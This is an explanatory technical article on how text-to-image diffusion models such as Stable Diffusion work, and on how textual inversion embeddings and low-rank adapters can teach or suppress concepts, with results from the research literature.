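# Using learned concept embeddings and low-rank adapters to suppress concepts in image models

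## How a text-to-image model turns words into a picture

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. One of the best known is Stable Diffusion, which the Munich research group CompVis, the company Stability AI and the non-profit LAION released in August 2022. Anyone can download its weights, the numbers set during training, and alter them. Many people do this to add a particular toy or a painter's style, which takes only a handful of photographs and produces a small file. The same kind of file can also work in reverse and keep something out of the pictures. How it does so, and where it fails, depends on which part of the model it acts on.

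### One prompt, step by step

A tokenizer splits a prompt such as "a photo of the Eiffel Tower" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its index in a fixed dictionary. The program uses this index to look up the token's embedding, a vector stored in a table (768 numbers per token in Stable Diffusion 1.x). At this stage, "tower" has the same vector in "Eiffel Tower" as in "water tower". *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that teaches a model a new concept by learning a new embedding vector for it.

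The text encoder turns the looked-up vectors into new ones that depend on context. It is a transformer, a neural network whose layers let each position in a sequence draw on other positions. Stable Diffusion 1.x uses the text half of CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs to place a caption and a matching picture close together in one space. The encoder's output always has 77 positions, with padding after a short prompt, so the Eiffel Tower prompt becomes a 77 × 768 grid of numbers.

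The picture starts as noise. Older diffusion models worked directly on pixels, which is slow. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) moved the work into a compressed version of the image called a latent. They first train a separate autoencoder to compress images into latents and expand latents back into images. A colour image of 512 × 512 pixels becomes a latent of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers, 48 times fewer than in the original, according to *Stable Diffusion with Diffusers* (2022), a walk-through by Hugging Face, whose software many people use to run the model. To draw the Eiffel Tower, the program fills a latent of this size with random numbers. Changing these numbers gives a different picture for the same prompt, while reusing them gives the same picture again.

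A second network, the U-Net, receives the noisy latent and the encoded prompt and predicts which part of the latent is noise. A routine called a scheduler uses the prediction to compute a slightly cleaner latent, and the cycle repeats, about 50 times by default. Using fewer rounds saves time but lowers image quality. When Hugging Face cut the number to 15 for a picture of an astronaut on a horse, the picture kept its layout, but the spacesuit and the horse were malformed. After the last round, the autoencoder's decoder expands the latent into pixels in a single pass.

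The prompt enters the U-Net through layers called cross-attention. Each location in the network's internal image grid yields a query vector, and each of the 77 text vectors yields a key and a value. Three matrices of learned weights do the converting. With the queries, keys and values stacked up as Q, K and V, the layer computes

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ scores how well every location matches every token. The softmax turns one location's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the location then receives the values mixed in those proportions. A location in the middle of the frame might give most of its weight to "Eiffel" and "Tower", and one near the edge might give them hardly any. Everything that the prompt contributes to the picture passes through the key and value matrices, which makes them a favourite place to intervene for anyone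 who wants to remove a concept.

### How the model learns, and how a prompt gets its grip

Nobody writes a description of the Eiffel Tower into the model. Training takes a captioned image, compresses it to a clean latent z₀, draws random noise ε and a time step t, and mixes the two:

zₜ = αₜz₀ + σₜε

The step t fixes the proportions. At a moderate noise level αₜ might be 0.8 and σₜ 0.6 (in this family of models their squares add up to one). The network then has to guess the noise, and training adjusts its weights to lower the loss

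L = E[ ‖ε − e(zₜ, t, c)‖² ]

Here ε is the true noise and e(zₜ, t, c) is the network's prediction of it, given the noisy latent zₜ, the time step t and the encoded caption c. The squared double bars sum the squared differences over all the numbers in the latent, and E averages over images, captions, time steps and draws of noise. Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder along with the U-Net on this loss. Stable Diffusion's developers left CLIP's text encoder unchanged, according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*.

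A caption helps the network guess what is in a noisy image. If the caption mentions the Eiffel Tower, a faint vertical smear in the noise is probably iron lattice, and a network that uses this hint makes smaller errors than one that ignores it. Training on many captioned photographs stores this association in the network's weights. It is spread across them and mixed with everything else the model can draw, so no one can look up an entry for the Eiffel Tower and delete it.

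The hold that a caption gains in this way is rather loose, and nearly all users tighten it with classifier-free guidance, a technique that Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. At every step the program makes two noise predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty text, and exaggerates the difference between them:

e = e(empty) + s · [e(prompt) − e(empty)]

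The number s is the guidance scale. At s = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at s = 1 the formula returns the plain prediction for the prompt. Stable Diffusion's default is 7.5. Suppose the network predicts 0.2 for one number in the latent when given empty text and 0.3 when given the prompt. Guidance at 7.5 then returns 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95, well above both predictions. One network can make both predictions because it is sometimes trained without the caption. CompVis dropped 10% of captions for this purpose in versions 1.3 and 1.4.

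Ho and Salimans motivate the formula with an implicit classifier, not a separate network. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a noisy image given the prompt, divided by its probability without any prompt, is proportional to the probability of the prompt given the image. Guidance moves the latent toward images for which this ratio is high. They note that this interpretation is inexact, since the difference between two imperfect predictions need not correspond to any real classifier.

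Classifier-free guidance makes generated images more realistic but less varied. Rombach and colleagues found that a modest guidance scale of 1.5 lowered their text-to-image model's FID, which measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, from 23.31 to 12.63. In a related model that generates images from category names, the same scale raised precision (roughly, the share of outputs that look real) from 0.71 to 0.87 but lowered recall (the share of real images' variety that the outputs cover) from 0.62 to 0.48.

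At each step, guidance at a scale of 7.5 takes 7.5 times the prediction for the prompt and subtracts 6.5 times the prediction for the empty text. A negative prompt is a description of something unwanted that the user puts in place of the empty text, so the program subtracts the prediction for that description instead.

### What counts as a concept, and as removing one

*Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, a survey of the field by Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), defines a concept as "a semantically meaningful and generative unit". Its examples include the Eiffel Tower, Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, freedom and violence. Here, a concept is anything that a prompt can make appear in an image: an object, a person, a style, an attribute or a kind of content. The target concept is the one to suppress.

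Even a concept as specific as the Eiffel Tower has unclear boundaries. It could include the half-size replica in front of a casino in Las Vegas, a key ring or a child's drawing. Tokyo Tower has a similar design but is plainly a different building, so it is a related concept that the model should still be able to draw after the Eiffel Tower is suppressed. Someone has to decide where these boundaries lie before anyone can measure whether a method works, and that decision can't be derived from the model or the mathematics. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with Spiderman. Removing every copyrighted Spiderman picture from the training data would still leave photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween, but removing everything related, including comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue, would remove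 far more than anyone wanted.

Here, suppression means any method that acts on image generation to keep the target out of the image, whether or not the model's weights change. Erasure is suppression that changes the weights or adds trained parts to the model. The term is customary but somewhat misleading, since an erased model may still hold what it needs to draw the target. Bogen and colleagues use "suppression" more broadly, to include filters around the model. They note that these methods make an output less likely but do not guarantee that it can never occur, which is also true of suppression in the narrower sense. Most suppression methods also assume that a concept occupies a part of the model's internal representations at least partly separate from the rest, which Xie and colleagues call the disentanglement hypothesis. If the Eiffel Tower shares most of its representation with lattice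 towers in general, it may be impossible to remove it without affecting them too.

One older, simpler way to keep a concept out of pictures is to filter the training data and train again from scratch. This takes a lot of computing time, which CompVis put at 150,000 hours on A100 graphics processors for the first Stable Diffusion. The retrained model can also still produce the concept even when the filtering succeeds. Bogen and colleagues show this with CommonCanvas, a model trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Its training set contains no unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it does contain people's own photographs from places like Disney World, and the prompt "Mickey Mouse" still produces a recognisable Mickey.

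An operator can instead block prompts, using a word list or a language model that checks each request before generation starts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) covers this approach. A word list that blocks "Eiffel Tower" will miss "the iron tower that Paris built for the 1889 world's fair". The operator can also screen the finished image. Stable Diffusion came with a filter that returned a black picture when it detected sexual content. Such a filter stays in place on a company's server, but someone who runs the model at home can delete it from the program. A screening filter must also be able to recognise what it blocks, so the system still contains a representation of the target, as Bogen and colleagues point out. Compared with these alternatives, suppression is attractive because it needs no retraining from scratch and does not depend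 only on the wording of the prompt. An operator can use all of these methods together.

Sexual imagery is the first concern in much of the literature on suppressing concepts. Stable Diffusion's training images came from LAION-5B, which contains adult material, and CompVis's model card calls the model "not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms". The card also lists impersonating people without their consent as misuse, and real people's likenesses are a second common target. Living artists object to models that imitate their style on request. Owners of trademarked and copyrighted characters object to copies, which courts assess for "substantial similarity", a legal test that depends on judgement and that no program can compute. Researchers have largely designed their experiments around these demands. *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, by Lee,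 Lim and Chun, for example, removes 50 celebrities, explicit content and 100 artistic styles.

### Newer models

Lee, Lim and Chun ran those tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. Ziv and Sharif (2026) observe in *Haste Makes Waste?* that researchers designed and evaluated most erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.x models. The leading open-weight models have since changed in ways that matter for suppression.

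Newer image models use a transformer instead of a U-Net. Stable Diffusion 3, introduced in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), has up to 8 billion parameters, and its competitor Flux has 12 billion, compared with fewer than 1 billion in the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.x. These transformers process text and image together as sequences of vectors and have no separate cross-attention layers. A method that edits the key and value matrices of those layers must therefore be applied elsewhere, and Ziv and Sharif apply such edits to the layers where the text first enters the transformer.

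The training target differs as well. In flow matching, noise and image mix along a straight line, zₜ = (1 − σₜ)z₀ + σₜε, and the network predicts the velocity ε − z₀, the direction of that line, instead of the noise. The loss is still a squared error, and guidance uses the same formula with velocities in place of noise predictions. It is debatable how much this difference matters. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) treats earlier erasure methods as not directly applicable to flow matching, while *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) describes both kinds of model with one set of equations, changing only the mixing coefficients and the predicted quantity.

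Text encoders have grown too. Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux use T5, a large language model from Google, alongside CLIP. *oboro* (2025), which presents another image model of the new type, says that CLIP determines what is drawn, while T5 handles syntax, spatial relations and spelling. A vector learned for a concept in CLIP's embedding table has no counterpart in T5's unless someone trains one.

Faster generation may be the change that most complicates concept suppression. Some recent models need only one to four steps because their developers trained them to imitate the guided output of a slower model. Guidance is then part of the weights, and the program no longer makes a separate prediction for the empty text, so a negative prompt has nothing to replace. Changing the weights can still erase concepts in these models, but it works less well. Low-rank adapters carry over to newer models more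 easily than most tools because they can attach to any weight matrix, whether in a transformer or a U-Net. EraseAnything, an erasure method made for the newer models, uses them.

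## Textual inversion: learning a word for a concept from a few images

Textual inversion gives a model a word for something that a user can photograph but can't easily describe. Gal and colleagues, who published the method in August 2022, call the new word a pseudo-word and write it as S*. A user who has trained S* on photos of a particular teapot can use it in prompts like any other noun, as in "an oil painting of S*" or "S* on the beach". Training produces a single token embedding and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

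### How the search works

The user starts with three to five photographs of the teapot, preferably against different backgrounds and from different sides. The program adds S* to the tokenizer's dictionary and starts it with the vector of an ordinary word that roughly fits, such as "pot". Gal and colleagues started from "cat" and "sculpture" for two of their concepts. The program then picks one of the photographs at random and adds noise to it, as in the model's original training. It makes the caption by putting S* into a random template from a fixed list, such as "a photo of a S*", "a close-up photo of the S*" or "a rendition of the S*". The templates contain very little information about the picture, so S* has to capture whatever is particular about it. For a style, the caption is "a painting in the style of S*".

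Gradient descent traces the error of the noise prediction back through the U-Net and the text encoder to the vector for S*, then shifts the vector slightly in the direction that reduces it. After many rounds this approximates

v* = argmin_v E[ ‖ε − e(zₜ, t, c(y, v))‖² ]

Here v is a candidate vector, y is the template, and c(y, v) is the encoded caption with v in the place of S*. This is the model's ordinary training loss, with the user's photographs and the templates as its data, and only v may change. (Some removal methods reverse this objective in order to forget a concept.)

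Gal and colleagues used the 1.4-billion-parameter model of Rombach and colleagues, which has a BERT-type text encoder rather than CLIP. They trained for 5,000 steps on two V100 graphics processors with a batch size of four and a base learning rate of 0.005, which their code scaled up to 0.04. If each processor handles four images at a time, they trained on 40,000 noisy images, or 8,000 from each of five photographs. One concept took about two hours, which is long for a single vector, because every step propagates the error back through the whole frozen network.

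### Likeness against editability

A useful pseudo-word should reproduce the teapot and let the rest of the prompt take effect. Gal and colleagues measured both with CLIP. For likeness, they generated 64 images of each concept from "A photo of S*" and averaged their similarity to the training photographs. For editability, they generated 64 images for each prompt, such as "A photo of S* on the moon" or "Elmo holding a S*", and measured their similarity to the prompt's text with S* removed.

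By the first measure, the generated images resembled the training photographs about as much as those photographs resembled one another. Gal and colleagues advise taking this result "with a grain of salt" because CLIP is mostly sensitive to what kind of thing a picture shows and less sensitive to the object's exact shape. They report that the method often captures the essence of an object but gets its precise form wrong. *Personalized Text-to-Image Generation with Auto-Regressive Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists scores from a harder test, in which 30 objects and pets have to appear in new settings and likeness is measured with a different image network, DINO. Textual inversion scores 0.569, and DreamBooth, which retrains the model's weights on the photographs, scores 0.668. Real photographs of the same subject score 0.774.

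The researchers also compared S* with written descriptions. They showed crowd workers four photographs of each concept and asked for a description from which an artist could recreate it. For each concept, they collected five captions of up to 12 words and five of up to 30. Images from these captions looked less like the object than images from S*, as one would expect for details that are hard to describe, such as the colour pattern on a teapot. The caption images also matched the rest of the prompt less well. Gal and colleagues suspect that the model attends to only some of the words in a long prompt, so if a prompt spends 30 words describing a teapot, the model may leave out the beach the teapot should stand on. In a user study with 1,200 responses, people ranked the outputs of five set-ups by likeness to the concept or by match with a text, and the rankings agreed with the CLIP scores.

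Likeness trades off against editability. The farther a learned vector moves from the vectors of real words, the more detail of the object it captures, but the worse it responds to the rest of the prompt. Users can adjust this trade-off through the learning rate, for which Gal and colleagues tried values from 0.0001 to 0.02. Training on more photographs also moves the vector away from real words. In a test with 1 to 25 photographs of one headless sculpture, about five worked best, but a single object is weak evidence for a general rule.

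Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, traced much of the problem to the length of the learned vector. Ordinary token embeddings in the model they examined are about 0.4 long, while learned ones often exceed 20. With such a long vector, a prompt for a painting of the user's dog in a Santa hat may produce the dog without the hat.

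Two features of the text encoder explain the effect. First, the encoder adds a vector marking the token's position in the prompt to each token's vector, then rescales the sum to a standard length. If the token's vector is 50 times longer than usual, the position signal shrinks to about a fiftieth of its usual share. Second, each layer adds a correction of limited size, which can turn a short vector a long way but barely turns a long one, so the learned word takes in little information from neighbouring words. Kim and colleagues found that a small classifier could identify the position of ordinary tokens from the rescaled signal with 100% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to almost zero for learned embeddings. They also found that the learned vectors turned by an average of 21 degrees per layer, compared with 34 degrees for vectors of normal length.

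Their remedy fixes the embedding's length at the vocabulary's average and trains only its direction, with a weak pull toward the ordinary word for the object. In SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.x, this raised the match with the prompt from 0.292 to 0.522 but lowered likeness from 0.561 to 0.450, so part of the gain came from trading likeness for prompt match. In the newer model SANA 1.5, the match rose from 0.621 to 0.744 without a loss of likeness, which stayed at 0.48.

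### Why one vector can be enough

The 768 numbers of a Stable Diffusion 1.x embedding take up about 3 kilobytes at four bytes each, plus a little for the file's labels. A single colour photograph of 512 × 512 pixels holds 786,432 numbers, so the embedding can't be a compressed copy of the training pictures. It doesn't need to be, because the frozen model has already learned about glaze, spouts, handles and painted flowers, and the vector only has to make it produce the right combination.

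Textual inversion therefore adds no drawing ability. Before the search, the model could already have produced anything that S* produces if it had been given the same 768 numbers. The search makes more of that existing ability accessible, because the dictionary contains only about 49,000 vectors and most other possible vectors don't correspond to any entry.

Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Concepts Across Models*, studied how these points are distributed. They trained 4,800 embeddings for 40 concepts from four image collections, using three models: Stable Diffusion 2.1, one that locates objects in pictures and one that classifies pictures. They started each vector at an unrelated word and limited how far it could move. Moving half the distance to the nearest other word in the vocabulary was enough to learn the concept, and letting the vector move farther did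 not improve the results. For example, one vector whose nearest word was "cat" made Stable Diffusion draw a red vase.

Trabucco and colleagues showed how this can happen by cutting the text encoder short and generating pictures from the output of its early layers. A vector they had trained for a sombrero, starting from "strawberry", still produced strawberries from the early layers, and the sombrero appeared only in the last layers. They compare such vectors to adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that flip a model's output. The nearest dictionary word is therefore a poor guide to the images a learned embedding will produce.

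These results also suggest that the starting word matters little. Kim and colleagues found something similar for ordinary textual inversion in SDXL, where having a vision-language model choose the starting words raised likeness only from 0.561 to 0.583 and lowered the match with the prompt from 0.292 to 0.273. But Trabucco and colleagues scored generated images by whether a classifier recognised the right kind of object in them. A vector near "strawberry" could pass that test and still produce images that match the rest of the prompt less well than those from a vector near "hat".

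### When the examples share something by accident

Suppose all five photographs show the teapot on the same red tablecloth. The loss doesn't distinguish the teapot from the cloth. Predicting a red patch under the pot reduces the error on every photograph, and since no caption mentions a tablecloth, only S* can encode this information. The learned word then means something like "this teapot on red cloth". S* also encodes the direction of the spout if it always points left. If the red cloth appears in only one of the five photographs, encoding it reduces the error on that photograph but increases it on the other four.

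Gal and colleagues used the same mechanism deliberately. The prompt "doctor" produced a narrow range of people, so they learned a new word from a small, more diverse set of images, and that word produced doctors of more varied gender and ethnicity. The embedding reflects the make-up of its example images, whether or not the user intended it.

The simplest way to keep the background out of the learned word is to use varied photographs. Gal and colleagues also tried giving each photograph its own extra word, with captions such as "A photo of S* with S₁", so that S₁ could absorb the background instead of S*. This did not improve on the basic method overall. Sun and colleagues later found that the extra words helped in a different type of model when only half of the captions included them. If every caption included them, the model drew the subject less well once the user left them out, while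 omitting them from all captions made it harder to keep irrelevant content away. Another option is to describe the background in the captions. *Textual Inversion*, a manual page for the training program sd-scripts, has users write their own captions around the new word. A caption such as "S* on a red tablecloth" should give the cloth its own words and leave less of it for S* to absorb.

An embedding learned from photos of a teapot may also encode a tablecloth that appears in them. This is a nuisance when generating teapots but worse when suppressing them, because the embedding may suppress tablecloths too.

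### When the model can't draw the concept

If no input can make the frozen model produce a certain shape, no embedding can either, and the search finds only the closest shape the model can produce. Sun and colleagues met this limit in Lumina-mGPT, a 7-billion-parameter model that generates an image piece by piece, as a language model generates text. A learned embedding alone did not reproduce their subjects accurately. When they tried to make it memorise a single training example, the loss fell slightly and then stopped falling. The search may have missed a suitable embedding, since this result doesn't prove that none exists. But about 70 further steps in which the model's own weights could change raised the likeness score to 0.671, about the level of DreamBooth.

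Gal and colleagues first learned a word for a concept, then fine-tuned the image generator around that word. This improved the shapes, but at high guidance scales the images no longer matched even simple prompts. They thought a more careful version of the method might avoid this.

### Several vectors for one concept

Gal and colleagues tested whether two or three vectors would capture a concept better than one. They used the extra vectors either from the start or in stages, adding a second after 2,000 steps and a third after 4,000. Likeness stayed about the same as with one vector, and editability got considerably worse. Each extra vector also takes up one of CLIP's 77 prompt positions. The sd-scripts manual still describes using two to four vectors as common.

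*BRAT* (Baker, 2024) added a penalty that pushes the vectors for one concept toward right angles, so that they don't all encode the same thing. Baker concludes that the extra vectors make images resemble the concept more but match the prompt less. His figures support this for two set-ups with a T5 text encoder, but in Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its own CLIP encoder, three extra vectors raised both content similarity (from 0.315 to 0.347) and the match with the prompt (from 0.203 to 0.210). Whether extra vectors weaken the match with the prompt may depend on how poorly the single vector performed. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, Baker found that the basic method tended to overfit and that the prompt sometimes had no effect.

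Other variants spread the vectors over the drawing process. P+ uses a different embedding for each of 16 layers of the U-Net, and NeTI trains a small network that adjusts the embedding to the layer and the time step. Kim and colleagues compared both with their own method, DTI:

| Method | Likeness, SD 1.5 | Match with prompt, SD 1.5 | Likeness, SD 2.1 | Match with prompt, SD 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
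| P+ | 0.273 | 0.719 | 0.238 | 0.663 |
| NeTI | 0.408 | 0.579 | 0.565 | 0.517 |
| DTI | 0.418 | 0.554 | 0.469 | 0.568 |

Kim and colleagues consider DTI the best balance between likeness and prompt fidelity in both models. The results look more like three points on one trade-off curve, where a closer likeness means following the prompt less closely. DTI is simpler, though, because it stores one vector of ordinary size.

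### Moving an embedding to another model

An embedding is a set of coordinates in one text encoder's space, so it works in any model that shares the encoder and hasn't otherwise changed much. Gal and colleagues used their learned words without modification in an image-editing system built on the same base model.

A learned embedding may not even load in a model with a different text encoder. Stable Diffusion 2.x replaced the CLIP encoder of version 1.x with a larger one whose embeddings have 1,024 numbers, according to sd-scripts' *Stable Diffusion*. A user who tried a 2.x embedding in a version 1.x model got only an error message, according to beyondbored's forum post *Using this embedding reports "Sizes of tensors must match"*. SDXL has two text encoders and needs a separate embedding for each, as Hugging Face's *Textual inversion* explains.

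A matrix can convert an embedding to the size another model uses. Trabucco and colleagues computed one from the more than 40,000 words their models share, choosing the matrix that maps the words' vectors in one model to their vectors in the other with the smallest squared error. They then used it to convert learned embeddings. For everyday categories, embeddings from the classifier reached up to 84% of the performance of embeddings trained directly for Stable Diffusion, but individual subjects lost their fine details. Embeddings from the object detector reached at most 30%. Embeddings converted from Stable Diffusion reached up to 59% in the classifier and 28% in the detector.

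A converted vector tends to act like the nearest word in both models' vocabularies. The matrix carries over the general vocabulary but loses the small displacement that distinguished S* from "dog" or "vase". This fits the finding that the displacement relies on the last layers of one particular encoder. None of these pairs were two image generators, so conversion might work better between two closely related ones. In practice, people train a new embedding for each text encoder.

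### On current models

Training has become much faster. Kim and colleagues need about 7 minutes per subject for SDXL and 30 for SANA 1.5 on one GPU. *Zero-Shot Personalization of Objects via Textual Inversion* (2026) trains a small network to predict the embedding from CLIP's features of an image and its text, instead of searching for it. The method takes 2 seconds per object, compared with 2,400 for textual inversion, but it also involves fine-tuning the image model beforehand.

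Textual inversion is harder with large text encoders. Baker tried it on PixArt, an image transformer with a 4.3-billion-parameter T5 encoder, and gave up because training was so slow, even at a higher learning rate. With the language model Llama 2 as the encoder, the embedding often failed to learn the concept at all. A smaller T5 encoder, connected through an adapter, did work. Size alone can't be the obstacle, though, because Kim and colleagues got good results with both the original method and their own on SANA 1.5, which also uses a language model, Google's Gemma, as its text encoder.

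Flux has two text encoders. CLIP has 120 million parameters and T5 has 5 billion, according to *NanoFLUX* (2026), and T5 supplies the token-by-token description of the prompt. A new word added only to CLIP therefore bypasses the main way text influences the image. Hugging Face's *Advanced Flux Dreambooth LoRA Training* (2024) describes a training script that can add the word to CLIP only or to both encoders. By default the script trains a low-rank adapter alongside the embedding, but users can switch the adapter off. Its developers suggest that Flux's knowledge is broad enough that an embedding alone might work for some concepts, and they present this as something to try.

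Few people seem to rely on textual inversion for newer models. The sd-scripts manual covers it for Stable Diffusion 1.x, 2.x and SDXL, but refers users of Flux, Stable Diffusion 3 and Lumina to low-rank adapters or full fine-tuning. *Decoupled Guidance* (2026), which compares methods for learning a subject, similarly runs textual inversion and its variants on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and SDXL, but uses a low-rank adapter for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

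## Low-rank adaptation: storing a concept as a small change to the weights

A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, changes the model's weights, so it can teach the model to draw shapes that no embedding would produce. Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced the technique for language models in *LoRA* (2021). They wanted to adapt GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, to many tasks without storing a full copy of the model for each one. An adapter file stores only the difference between the original and adapted weights, in a compact form.

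### The formula

Ordinary training turns a weight matrix W₀ into another matrix of the same size. LoRA freezes W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k. The user picks the rank r and usually keeps it small. The constant α sets the strength of the change.

Some cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.x have a 640 × 768 key matrix, which turns an encoded token of 768 numbers into a key of 640 numbers. This matrix has 491,520 weights. At rank 4, B has 640 × 4 = 2,560 weights and A has 4 × 768 = 3,072, for a total of 5,632, or about 1.1% as many as the original matrix.

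Each row of A is a direction in the space of encoded tokens. Multiplying a token's vector by A gives four numbers, one for how far the vector points in each direction. Each column of B is a fixed vector of 640 numbers, and the four numbers determine how much of each column the layer adds to the key. At rank 1, A has one row and B has one column, so the adapter can only add a multiple of the same fixed vector for every token. Retraining the full matrix could use up to 640 independent row-column pairs.

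Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so the first step runs on the unchanged model. If both matrices started at zero, training would change neither, because each matrix's gradient is multiplied by the other matrix.

Very low ranks can be enough. When Hu and colleagues adapted GPT-3 to turn questions into database queries, it reached 73.4% accuracy with rank 1 and 73.5% with rank 64. They don't expect this to hold for every task, and give the example of a task in a different language from the one the model was trained on. They also found that, in the directions a rank-4 adapter changed in one of GPT-3's matrices, the original matrix had a magnitude of 0.32, compared with 0.02 in random directions. The adapter's change had a magnitude of 6.91, so it had mostly amplified directions that were already present in the matrix but very weak.

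### Scaling, merging and removing an adapter

Dividing by r keeps the strength roughly steady when the user tries another rank. Hu and colleagues set α to the first rank they tried and left it there. Programs that generate images usually offer one more multiplier, s:

W = W₀ + s · (α/r) · BA

At s = 1 the adapter works as trained, at 0.5 the program adds half the change, and at 0 the model behaves as it did originally. A negative s subtracts the change, which is one way to suppress a concept. The effect on the picture is not strictly proportional to s because later layers respond nonlinearly to the change.

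The program can keep the adapter separate and add its output at each layer, or it can merge the two by computing W once and storing it in place of W₀. A merged model is as large and as fast as the original. Subtracting the adapter's matrix product from W recovers W₀, up to rounding, which makes it quick to replace one adapter with another. Someone who has only the merged weights cannot separate the adapter from the original weights.

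### How an adapter learns from a few pictures

*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the usual training recipe. LoRA training follows it but changes only A and B instead of all the image network's weights.

Suppose a user has four photographs of a dog and captions each one "a [V] dog", where [V] stands for a rare token, often called the trigger word. Ruiz and colleagues found that ordinary words such as "unique" work less well, because training first has to detach them from their usual meaning. A random string such as "xxy5syt00" has a similar problem, since the tokenizer may split it into single letters that each have strong associations. The researchers therefore searched the tokenizer's vocabulary for short, rare tokens.

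Using the noun "dog" in the caption lets the model draw on what it learned about dogs in earlier training, such as how they look from behind. On five subjects, the likeness score was 0.744 with the correct noun, 0.454 with a wrong one and 0.303 with none. When the caption called a backpack a "can", some of the generated backpacks were cylindrical.

Because the caption contains "dog", training also pulls all other dogs toward the user's dog. To limit this, the original model first generates up to about 1,000 pictures from the prompt "a dog", and training mixes them with the photographs. In the notation used earlier, the loss becomes

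L = E[ ‖ε − e(zₜ, t, "a [V] dog")‖² ] + λ · E[ ‖ε′ − e(z′ₜ, t′, "a dog")‖² ]

The first term uses the user's photographs and the second uses the generated pictures. Ruiz and colleagues set λ, the weight of the second term, to 1. Training took about 1,000 steps, or five minutes on an A100 graphics processor.

The extra pictures reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Across 15 subjects, they lowered the similarity between the trained subject and random members of its class from 0.664 to 0.493. Likeness to the subject itself also fell slightly, from 0.712 to 0.684.

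The training method has changed little since then. *LILAC* (Lupaşcu, Ripa and colleagues, 2026) trained rank-64 adapters for the attention layers of Qwen-Image-Edit, a recent image transformer, using 1,000 training steps and a trigger word for each concept.

### Compared with textual inversion

In *Mix-of-Show*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested textual inversion and LoRA on pictures the model had generated and on pictures outside its range, such as characters in an unfamiliar anime style. Textual inversion reproduced the model's own pictures accurately but failed on the others, while LoRA captured both. They also trained an embedding and an adapter together and then removed the adapter. The embedding alone produced only something of the same general kind, so most of what distinguished the subject was in the adapter.

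An adapter takes up more space than a learned embedding. The U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.x has 128 attention matrices, and a rank-4 adapter for all of them has 797,184 numbers, or about 3.2 megabytes at four bytes each. That is roughly 1,000 times the size of a learned embedding and a thousandth of the size of the U-Net. A rank-64 adapter is 16 times as large as a rank-4 one.

The cleanest comparison of fidelity is between textual inversion and full DreamBooth training. Ruiz and colleagues ran both methods on Stable Diffusion and collected 1,800 judgements on likeness. People chose DreamBooth's image as the better likeness in 68% of comparisons and textual inversion's in 22%. When asked which image better matched the prompt, they chose DreamBooth's 81% of the time and textual inversion's 12%.

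*DreamBench++* (2024) includes a LoRA trained with the DreamBooth recipe. Seven people rated how well each method preserved the concept, and the language model GPT-4o rated the same thing by type of concept:

| Method | Human rating, all types | GPT-4o: animals | GPT-4o: objects | GPT-4o: styles | GPT-4o: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion, SD 1.5 | 0.316 | 0.502 | 0.305 | 0.358 | 0.358 |
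| DreamBooth, SD 1.5 | 0.453 | 0.640 | 0.488 | 0.476 | 0.199 |
| DreamBooth LoRA, SDXL | 0.571 | 0.751 | 0.543 | 0.718 | 0.311 |

The LoRA's lead over full DreamBooth is hard to interpret, because SDXL is a stronger model than Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each method also had only one reference image per concept, fewer than either recipe recommends. Textual inversion scored highest on people, though all three methods scored low there.

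Gu and colleagues compared LoRA with P+, the layer-by-layer variant of textual inversion, on the same base models. LoRA captured more of the subject (a likeness score of 0.816 against 0.752) but followed the rest of the prompt less closely (0.697 against 0.739). The variants of textual inversion show a similar trade-off.

A learned embedding has no effect unless its trigger word is in the prompt, whereas a loaded adapter affects every prompt because the altered matrices process every token. Leaving out the adapter's trigger word may make the user's dog less likely to appear, but the adapter remains active.

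### Why an adapter holds more than its concept

For an input vector x, the adapter adds (α/r)BAx to the layer's output. This is zero for every possible B only if x is at right angles to all the rows of A. A random vector of 768 numbers would be nearly at right angles to four given rows, with on average only 4/768, or about 0.5%, of its squared length in the space they span. Encoded prompts are far from random, though, because many share phrases such as "a photo of" and all come from the same encoder. Most adapters also alter self-attention matrices, which process the picture itself whatever the prompt contains.

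The loss does little to prevent such side effects because it is computed only on images captioned "a [V] dog" and "a dog". It does not increase if the model gets worse at generating lighthouses. As with textual inversion, the adapter can also learn anything the photographs have in common, including the background and the lighting.

Laria, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Open-World Forgetting in Generative Image Model Customization*, measured how much learning a single concept damages a model's other outputs. They taught Stable Diffusion ten concepts, such as a lamp and a cat, each separately and from about five images. They used DreamBooth with its extra class pictures, and Custom Diffusion, which trains only a new token and the key and value matrices of cross-attention. They ran 10,000 prompts written by real users through the original and altered models, starting from the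 same noise. Many pictures changed, even though most of the prompts had nothing to do with the new concept. Some changed only in colour or detail, while others no longer matched the prompt.

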